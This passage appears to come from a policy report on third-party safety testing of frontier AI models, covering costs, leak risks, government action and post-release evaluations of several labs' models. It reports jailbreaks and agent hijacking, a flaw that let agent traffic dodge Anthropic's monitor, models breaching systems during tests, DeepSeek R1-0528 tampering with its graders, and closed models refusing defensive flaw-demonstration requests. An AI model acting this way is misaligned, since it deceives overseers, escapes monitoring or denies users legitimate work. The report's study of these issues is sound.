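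Outside testing also takes time from the developer's own staff, including engineers. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave some testers versions with and without safeguards, access to the model's reasoning and selected results from OpenAI's own tests. It has since begun giving evaluators specific advice on getting the best performance from its models. Without such help, an outsider can easily underestimate a model. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on OpenAI's simulated network attacks when the surrounding software condensed earlier steps to keep the important details available.

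Giving testers secure access adds work. Charnock and colleagues recommend measures such as temporary accounts and logs of everything a tester does, but warn that a company may have no staff with the experience to set them up, or that those staff may be busy. Google DeepMind also vets each tester for independence and tailors query limits to the tester's needs. In August 2026, after some outside cyber tests went beyond their intended boundaries, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it agrees the scope, isolation and monitoring of such tests. The review will probably lead to more oversight.

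After testing, someone has to read the findings and check what evaluators want to publish. Even the outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment took several weeks. OpenAI staff shared records of the experiment, collected recommendations and wrote down their reasons for rejecting some of them.

Much of this work should take less time and staff after the first outside test, because a company can keep the same contract, secure system and contact person for the next model. Common standards would reduce the time newcomers spend negotiating terms.

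OpenAI and Google DeepMind both pay evaluators, but neither told the Institute how much. Bug bounties give a rough idea of what outside safety work costs. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, and Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new one. HandshakeAI's 149 hours of work on Muse Spark would cost about $45,000 at an assumed $300 an hour. A full set of tests by several organisations would cost much more, but money is unlikely to be what stops xAI, whose owner, SpaceX, agreed in 2026 to buy Cursor for $60 billion.

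xAI also has some experience of managing outside researchers. Its bug bounty pays up to $20,000 for conventional security flaws, such as exposed data, but explicitly excludes model behaviour and AI safety.

### Have companies blamed delay or workload?

No developer that declines outside testing, or says nothing about it, appears to have publicly cited delay or workload as its reason. Z.ai didn't explain its "no" to the Institute. For xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, that explanation is only an inference from how fast they release models or how many staff they may have.

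Organisations that take part in testing give the clearest statements about its workload. OpenAI did not ask outsiders to repeat its gpt-oss experiment because the work was "resource-intensive", and METR cited a lack of capacity when it chose not to test GPT-5.5 directly. A developer willing to have its model tested may therefore still struggle to find someone to do it.

In May 2026 the White House drafted an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release. Unnamed technology companies pushed to cut this to 14 days, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Fourteen days would still have been close to the two to three weeks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already giving outside testers.

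Trump then postponed signing the order. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, had warned Trump that the reviews would become a licensing system in practice and slow down releases. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly called Trump as well. Both denied influencing the decision, and Musk wrote that he still didn't know "what was in that executive order".

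This dispute doesn't prove that xAI or Meta avoids outside testing because of delay. Sacks wasn't speaking for either company, and a 90-day government review is more than four times as long as a three-week private test. xAI had also signed its testing agreement with CAISI two weeks earlier, and Meta had just published the work of its private testers.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June with a review window of up to 30 days, which CGTN (2026) described as a compromise. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for those 30 days in their release schedules. Assuming the same 15 days of other work, a full 30-day review would add 15 days to the schedule.

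### Fast developers that test anyway

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also compete on speed, yet both use outside testers. METR evaluated GPT-5.4, and five organisations tested GPT-5.5 before its April release. UK AISI was running cyber tests on GPT-5.6 Sol by late July, though these may not have been pre-release tests. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the government review even when the draft order allowed 90 days for it. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) described technology companies as broadly supportive of model testing.

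This is good evidence that frequent releases don't rule out outside testing, but weaker evidence that testing fits easily into these companies' schedules. They may have delayed releases without disclosing it, or given testers less time to avoid delays. Google DeepMind's longest test lasted more than three weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and three weeks or less for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The change could reflect pressure to release faster, or it could be a sensible choice, since Google regarded 3.1 Pro as an update to a model it had already assessed more fully. OpenAI makes time for outside tests partly by letting its own staff use a model widely before the testers have finished. This avoids delaying the launch but exposes the company to any risks from internal use.

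### Do smaller developers face a heavier burden?

Outside testing is probably harder on small companies than on large ones, because much of the work is the same for both. Setting up secure access or negotiating a contract might take one engineer and one lawyer several weeks at either, but a small company has fewer engineers and lawyers. It may also have trouble getting evaluators' attention, because they are short of capacity.

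Smaller developers have also had less information about government testing, which makes it hard to plan launches around it. In August 2026, the White House gave selected companies a preview of its framework for reviewing models before release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out. More than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework, but it was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

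Outside testing is harder to staff for open-weight models because the most informative test includes retraining the model for harmful tasks, as OpenAI tried with gpt-oss. DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot and Z.ai may struggle to hire people who can do this well. They could still commission simpler tests, and the governments' assessment of Kimi K3 shows that capable evaluators sometimes examine an open model's abilities without being hired to.

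Small size is a poor explanation for xAI or Alibaba limiting outside testing, since both have far larger companies behind them. Even for a smaller developer, the delay can be modest. Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days after launching the model. A 21-day outside test that began at launch would have delayed the weights by nine days, while customers continued to use the model through Moonshot's own service.

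## What could outside testers leak, and who could use what they find?

Outside testers learn things about an unreleased model that its developer would rather keep private. A thief might use the testers' access to reach the model's weights, and a competitor might learn what the developer plans to release and when. An embarrassing result might reach the press, or a government might act on it. Anthropic and OpenAI have themselves raised the worry about competitors. The other worries come mainly from researchers describing what developers might fear, so they are weaker evidence of why any particular company declines testing.

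### Stolen weights

Most outside testers never have a model's weights, so a dishonest tester could leak the model's answers but not the model itself. Giving testers a helpful-only version adds another danger, because anyone who got a tester's login could ask that version for help with a cyberattack.

Grey-box access increases the danger. Charnock and colleagues point out in their paper on access levels that a tester could use the model's next-token probabilities to work out its size and architecture. White-box access is the most dangerous because it exposes the weights. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting testers run only certain operations on them.

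Attackers might also exploit an honest tester's access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that attackers who took over an evaluator's remote access could copy the weights, remove safety controls or insert a backdoor.

Something similar happened in April 2026, though without any reported theft of weights. Anthropic announced that it would give only a limited number of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement. They reportedly used the login of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and found the model using details from a data breach at another company (SiliconANGLE, 2026).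 The group kept using Mythos regularly, though reportedly not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor.

This comes close to a leak by an outside tester, but it is unclear which contractor was involved or whether it did safety testing. It is also unclear whether a safety evaluator has ever leaked a model's weights. Neither the evaluator nor the developer would have much reason to announce a leak, so the lack of a well-known case is only weak evidence that it has never happened.

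Fear of theft is a poor explanation for why DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Mistral would limit outside testing, because they publish the weights of leading models themselves. At worst, a tester could leak the weights a few weeks early. The fear makes more sense for a developer that keeps its weights private, as xAI did with Grok 4. But xAI still gave testers a helpful-only version of that model, if its account of its outside testing is true.

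### Secrets that competitors could use

Testers can learn valuable information without access to the model's weights. A tester with early access knows that a new model exists and roughly when it will come out, and can see within a few days how much better it is than the last one. Some testers can also read the model's chain of thought, which a developer may hide from customers. A competitor that obtained enough of that text could train its own model to imitate the reasoning.

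Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they worried that findings could reveal trade secrets. Both companies still use outside testers. Their concern explains why they want strict contracts, but it doesn't show that xAI or the Chinese developers avoid testers for the same reason.

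Evaluators who work for several competitors make the problem harder. Apollo Research, for example, has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Charnock and colleagues note in the access paper that even an evaluator who keeps every confidence could unintentionally carry know-how from one client to the next.

In late July 2026, Irregular, the security firm that tested GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Irregular considered the breaches a single issue, but the companies disclosed them separately. Google was the last to do so, and by then Ofonagoro (2026) had connected the other three cases in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*.

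No trade secrets appear to have leaked. Irregular knew about all four cases well before the public did, which suggests that a shared evaluator can keep quiet about its clients. Its silence benefited the clients, but other people needed to know that such tests could go wrong. By late August, developers and security firms were debating whether to run cyber tests online, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). Running them offline keeps the model contained but makes the test less like a real attack.

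Other industries limit the spread of know-how with cooling-off periods. In the United States, some senior bank examiners can't take paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it. With strong enough restrictions, evaluators might be a smaller risk than the developer's own employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. But such rules would deter some specialists from a job that already has too few qualified people.

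Secrecy about release dates is not a convincing reason for xAI to avoid safety testers. Musk announces models in advance, and the many firms that measured Grok 4.6's usefulness may have known the date too.

### Bad publicity

Developers control much of what the public hears about a commissioned test. A company like OpenAI, with the right to approve publication and the final say over the model card, can usually keep a bad result out of the news, at least for a while. It can't do the same with people who test the public product after release, so declining outside tests is a poor way to avoid criticism.

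Anthropic and OpenAI cited trade secrets when they asked for control over publication. That control would also let them withhold embarrassing findings that contain no secrets, but it is only an inference that they want it for that purpose. Meta did publish Apollo's unflattering findings about Muse Spark.

However, confidentiality terms do not bind courts. After a data breach at the US bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. A plaintiff might obtain an evaluator's unpublished findings the same way and use them to argue that the developer knew about a danger before release. A developer that never commissioned the test would have no such report to hand over.

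Charnock and colleagues worry that voluntary assessments could expose well-intentioned companies to legal and reputational risks while shielding those that don't take part. They make this point about evaluators working inside a company, but it applies to other voluntary tests too. It is one of the better self-interested arguments for declining, because controlling what testers publish doesn't remove these risks.

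One proposal for publishing test results would let the developer correct factual errors and redact sensitive details while the evaluator keeps control of the text. The evaluator would also state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. A more cautious developer could ask for an exit clause allowing it to withdraw before publication. But if developers used such clauses whenever a test went badly, the published results would make their models look safer than they are.

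### State action and the suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals without a licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

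The public evidence doesn't show that pre-release testing led to the order, though a developer could take the order as a warning against letting anyone look for dangerous capabilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions in his letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. It didn't say that this work had prompted the order.

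Anthropic later gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the researchers were testing the newly released model. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic about the problem. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else.

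Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported that a senior government official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem after the release. A source close to the company disputed this and said Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

There were also older tensions over who had Mythos, rather than over what testers had found in it. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. Officials were angry that Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organisations that were not on their approved list of 111. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the officials suspected of having ties to China.

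Government trials could have played some part in the order. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours (Defense One, 2026). Such a result could well have alarmed officials, but Warner's remark doesn't establish that the result contributed to the order or that it came from a test before release.

Anthropic thought the response was disproportionate. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and all eight models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared the Amazon report, also told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the findings (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). If they are right, developers have more reason to fear outside findings,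 because even a minor one can have severe consequences.

Declining pre-release tests wouldn't have protected Anthropic, though, since Amazon found the problem in a product that was already public. Finding it earlier might have given the company time to fix it before launch. But the government had taken part in pre-release testing, and that didn't protect Anthropic either. A source close to the company told Axios that officials knew about the planned release and didn't object.

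An administration official also told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. A developer might therefore prefer that no outside report show its model had reached that level. This is an inference about incentives, but the government did not focus only on Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

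The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic also promised the government more access to important models and their safeguards before release, so the dispute ended with plans for more outside testing.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks, so that future reactions would be more predictable. It would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could find them. A shared scale could stop officials from treating a small flaw as an emergency. The risk is that developers would be helping to write the standard for judging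 their own failures.

### What the protections cost

The most thorough way to protect secrets while giving evaluators deep access is to have them work on site. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. METR carried out the first one at a frontier developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

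The METR tester found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one case, changing a single setting could put an agent's traffic in the wrong category, making it much less likely to be monitored. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who could only send prompts to a model would probably have missed it.

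This was a test of Anthropic's internal systems, not of a model before release. The same arrangement could let evaluators study an unreleased model's internals without the developer sending anything sensitive over the internet. But evaluators on site may overhear conversations or see unrelated work. The developer can respond with locked rooms, escorts, company laptops and checks on what evaluators take home, all of which restrict their work.

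Being on site doesn't guarantee good access, either. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents.

Google DeepMind is trying a more technical solution. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to test proprietary models. In principle, an evaluator can run private questions on a private model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The system is less suitable for open-ended work, where a tester needs to examine a strange answer and decide what to try next.

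| Protection | What it protects | What the test may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Access only through an interface | Weights | Any method that needs the model's internals |
| Temporary accounts and activity logs | Logins, unreleased models | Some independence, because the developer can see what testers are trying |
| Limits on how long testers keep outputs and notes | Hidden reasoning, dangerous answers | The chance to recheck a result or compare it with the next model |
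| Secure rooms and company laptops | Weights, internal documents | The testers' own tools, and the help of colleagues elsewhere |
| Double-blind testing | The model and the test questions | Freedom to investigate unexpected results |
| Company review before publication | Trade secrets, reputation | Readers' confidence that the report includes the bad news |

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Musk has signalled general support for the idea. His support commits him to little until xAI signs a contract. Still, embedded evaluators would see far more of xAI than someone sending prompts to Grok, so his support is some evidence against the theory that xAI doesn't use outside testers more because it fears leaks.

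## What have outsiders found in these models after release?

Anyone can test a public chatbot or download open weights, even if the developer kept outsiders away from the model before release. Government institutes, nonprofits and academics have tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI and Meta. They found weak safeguards in many of these models, often using methods simple enough to have exposed the same problems before launch. They also found serious weaknesses in products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which do use outside testers.

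### DeepSeek

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, a revised R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

The biggest differences were in safety. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading US models to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

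An outside tester could easily have found the jailbreak problem before release, since CAISI used a well-known technique. By the time CAISI published its findings, R1 had been public for eight months and R1-0528 for four. DeepSeek had acknowledged in its *Nature* paper that month that a jailbroken R1 could be dangerous. It is unclear whether DeepSeek changed later models because of CAISI's findings, but it could do nothing about the copies people had already downloaded.

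CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. This time it covered only ability and cost. It estimated each model's ability from the tasks the model solved, much as an exam board might compare students who sat different papers. The chance of solving a task depends on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))*

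When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale like chess ratings, on which V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. At those scores, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models only two months old. V4 Pro did much worse on CAISI's private tests, which no developer could have trained on. On one of these, a programming test, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. An outside tester with private questions could have corrected DeepSeek's claim before launch, though overstating a model's ability is less serious than having weak safeguards.

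CAISI did not report whether V4 Pro was harder to jailbreak or hijack than its predecessors. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* partly addressed this question in July, reporting that V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks but that its refusals barely slowed the testers.

### Moonshot and Z.ai

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published an evaluation five weeks later. The model solved 40% of the hacking exercises in CyBench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. CAISI also measured political bias and found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI published no test of the model's safeguards, so the evaluation doesn't show whether the model would help a criminal.

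CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports mixed results from tests of the model's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison.

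GLM-5.2 did well against hijacking. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded, and it resisted tailored attacks for longer than other open models did, though not for as long as closed US models.

CAISI published these findings 22 days after the release of GLM-5.2. Z.ai had reported no safeguard or hijacking results. A pre-release tester could have found the weakness in a few days at most, since the ten tasks came from a public benchmark. It is unclear whether Z.ai responded, but a later model, GLM 5.3, had the same problem. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a study of ten models' responses to hacking tasks, recorded no refusals from GLM 5.3.

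CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, a week after its launch. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack networks, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Callahan (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* that Moonshot published the weights anyway four days later. In October, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data for K3.1 Pro, but it is unclear whether the institutes' findings influenced this.

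The institutes also found that K3 was worse at hacking than the best US models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in software that powers the Chrome browser. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

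K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, the same success rate OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.5 in April. The simulation has no defenders. The best closed models now succeed in six or seven of ten attempts. Still, within about three months of GPT-5.5's release, people could download a model that occasionally completed the same attack.

### The politics of CAISI's reports

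CAISI has a political reason to examine Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of them, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the CAISI report on DeepSeek as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, which wants US companies to win customers from Chinese ones.

Members of both parties in Congress treat these evaluations as part of the competition with China. Khanna (2026), a Democrat, complained to the Commerce Department in August that CAISI had no leader while Chinese models were advancing. In November, the Republican-led House Homeland Security Committee (2026) took part in a joint report that compared the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's network equipment and recommended building an American alternative. The report also warned that ordinary evaluations might miss differences in how Chinese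 models behave.

Some of CAISI's choices are open to criticism. In its safeguard tests, it ran the downloaded weights of GLM-5.2 without adding filters, while the US products had their filters on. This fairly tests what someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets, but it may understate the protection on Z.ai's own service, where CAISI acknowledged that results could differ. CAISI's 2025 report also listed political bias as a security concern, alongside hijacking and jailbreaks. Users may well want to know that a model repeats government propaganda, but this has little to do with whether it can help someone attack a network.

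When CAISI and UK AISI compared the models' hacking ability, they tested the closed US models with their filters off to measure the most they could do. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* pointed out that the public versions have those filters on. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a US model that scored far higher. K3's overall hacking score was also less certain than the others because it came from a single benchmark.

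But CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese developers. It found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 resistant to known hijacking attacks. For V4 Pro, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and reproduced some of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly. UK AISI, which has no mandate to show that American models are better, also placed GLM-5.2's hacking skills close to Opus 4.6's on short tasks. This is reassuring, but it isn't fully independent confirmation because the two institutes work together.

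The individual numbers are therefore probably sound. Politics has more influence on which models CAISI writes about than on the numbers themselves. CAISI publishes detailed descriptions of weaknesses in Chinese models, while many of its findings about US models are shared only with the companies and the government.

### METR's tests of DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok

METR's *Evaluation reports* page labels its work on OpenAI and Anthropic models "Partnership" and its work on DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models "No company involvement". METR accepts no payment for these evaluations, so it has less reason than a paid contractor to please a developer.

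METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. In June 2025 it published results for six DeepSeek and Qwen models, each of which attempted 131 tasks eight times.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 minutes |
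| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 minutes |
| OpenAI o3, for comparison | April 2025 | 92 minutes |

These estimates are rough, with a plausible range of 13 to 64 minutes for R1-0528. METR spent only about one working day per model trying to get the best performance from it, less than it had spent on some earlier models, and its method can't detect a model that deliberately underperforms. METR caught R1-0528 trying to cheat 15 times, usually by tampering with the tests that checked its work or writing answers to fit them, but none of the attempts earned full marks.

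METR also tested Grok 4, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025). In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdko reported that Grok 4's time horizon was 1 hour 50 minutes, longer than o3's and the longest of any model until GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August. So xAI had released the leading model at the time on this measure without a model card. It is unclear whether xAI cooperated with METR's test.

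A time horizon shows how much work a model can do unsupervised, which is useful to know before releasing it to the public. A long one is not a flaw, so DeepSeek and xAI had nothing to fix here.

### Grok

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) compared seven models, two of which only generate images. Most of the researchers work at universities, mainly Fudan University in Shanghai. The table gives their results for text, and higher scores mean safer behaviour.

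| Model | Standard safety tests | Jailbreak attacks | Tests in 18 languages | Compliance with regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 92% | 54% | 78% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 41% | 67% | 74% |
| Doubao 1.8 (ByteDance) | 82% | 31% | 52% | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL (Alibaba) | 80% | 33% | 64% | 77% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 67% | 46% | 46% | 46% |

Ma and colleagues describe Grok as last or nearly last on every measure, but in their results it ranked second out of five against jailbreaks. Grok's scores for languages and for regulation are both 45.97%, which could be a copying error. Its low score on standard tests is more convincing, because it also did badly on the equivalent tests with images, coming fourth, well behind the top three. xAI could have run these tests before release, since the tests relied on established benchmarks and documented attacks. It is unclear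 whether xAI responded to the study.

Qwen3-VL did fairly well on tests of regulatory compliance but badly on adversarial attacks. Ma and colleagues suggest that it follows explicit rules but does poorly when someone disguises a harmful request. China's required safety assessment, which relies on lists of questions, could encourage that pattern, though the study didn't test this explanation.

Much more harm came from Grok's image tools. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested Grok from November 2025 to January 2026 on its app, its website and its account on the social network X. The testers used accounts for teenagers aged 13 to 17. The nonprofit's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "unacceptable".

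Users got Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. The practice apparently began in June or July 2025 and spread widely in December. By early January, users were requesting an average of nearly 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to a Bloomberg figure that Common Sense Media cites. On 9 January xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers, and on 15 January it restricted the editing of images of real people. After that, Common Sense Media could still easily produce revealing images of real people.

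The testers found other failures with Kids Mode on, including sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas. In long conversations, a companion character meant for teenagers began to produce sexual content. Grok also encouraged some users who showed signs of mental illness to avoid professional help.

Common Sense Media's job is to warn parents, so it looked for things that would worry them, and it did not compare Grok with other chatbots in this assessment. These limits don't weaken its main findings, because the testers used no sophisticated jailbreaks. An outsider trying ordinary requests before launch could have noticed the image problem quickly.

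But testing Grok only for weapons and hacking would have missed it. The only outside test xAI described for Grok 4 was for hacking. Several failures also came from the product rather than the underlying model. For instance, the Grok account on X had looser content rules than the app. Outsiders would have needed early access to the finished features, and time for long conversations, to find such problems.

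### Tests that compare several companies

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested the four most widely used AI platforms: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. It did not test any Chinese product or any product from Meta or Mistral. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), all four produced information that could help someone carry out a physical attack. GAO gave two of them a scenario about explosives and the other two a scenario about the electrical grid. Each platform at first refused, removed information or suspended the account, but GAO got past the safeguards in every case, and each test took less than 12 hours.

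This shows that the problem extends beyond Grok. Readers can't tell how Grok compares with the others, because GAO tested each platform on only one scenario and labelled the results A to D without naming the products. GAO, which has no commercial stake in the outcome, did the work at the request of a member of Congress and checked the plans with experts.

Any of the four companies could have run a 12-hour test like this before release. The results became public on 18 November, at least five months after the tests. Company officials generally said they would keep improving safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell from these statements how long each weakness lasted.

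CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and used 18 scenarios about planning violence, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Eight of the ten, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Meta AI, gave help in more than half of their responses. Meta AI gave help in 97%, ASIS International reported. Claude refused most of the time and discouraged the user in 76% of responses.

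The results only partly fit the idea that companies without outside testers release less safe products. Meta AI's result fits, since the study came before Muse Spark and Meta had disclosed no outside testing of Llama 4. But ChatGPT and Gemini also helped more often than not, and their developers did use outside testers. The difference between Claude and ChatGPT suggests that a company's own safety training and its choices about what to refuse matter a great deal.

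Cisco, which sells security products, found similarly large differences. According to The Next Web, the company tested how 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI handled questions about biological weapons, and its attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time. That range alone does not show how xAI compared with the others.

*CyberDualEval*, published in November 2026, found a clearer split between closed and open models. Five of the seven closed models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a software flaw. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, refused five times across the study's 1,290 task stages, and MiMo, also open, refused ten times.

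The study shows that the open models would help almost anyone with hacking, but it doesn't show that the closed models, which refused more often, could distinguish defenders from criminals. The closed models' refusals included 157 lower-risk requests to demonstrate a flaw, which defenders also do to test their own systems. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 refused lower-risk requests (93%) more often than higher-risk ones (76%).

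### Do open weights make early access unnecessary?

A developer of open models could argue that it doesn't need to invite testers because anyone can download and test the model. This argument has some merit. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on its own servers without needing permission from Z.ai or DeepSeek, and neither company had a say in what it published. OpenAI's testers work under much stricter terms. Researchers with the weights can also study a model's internals and retrain it to remove its refusals, which gives them deeper access than OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta has reported giving anyone. UK AISI lists safety research among the benefits of open weights.

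The main problem with testing a model after release is that the results come too late to help the developer decide whether to publish the weights, though outsiders can still use them to warn users.

| Model | Weights public | First CAISI findings published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 8 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
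| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 22 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 4 days before the weights |

Outside testers have become faster, but they could test Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights only because the company launched it as a service first.

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can still change its product when it learns of a flaw after release, as xAI did with Grok's image tools. Once weights are published, the developer can't change the copies people have downloaded, and users can remove the model's refusals. The developer therefore needs to know before release what the model can do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar argument for testing open models for misuse.

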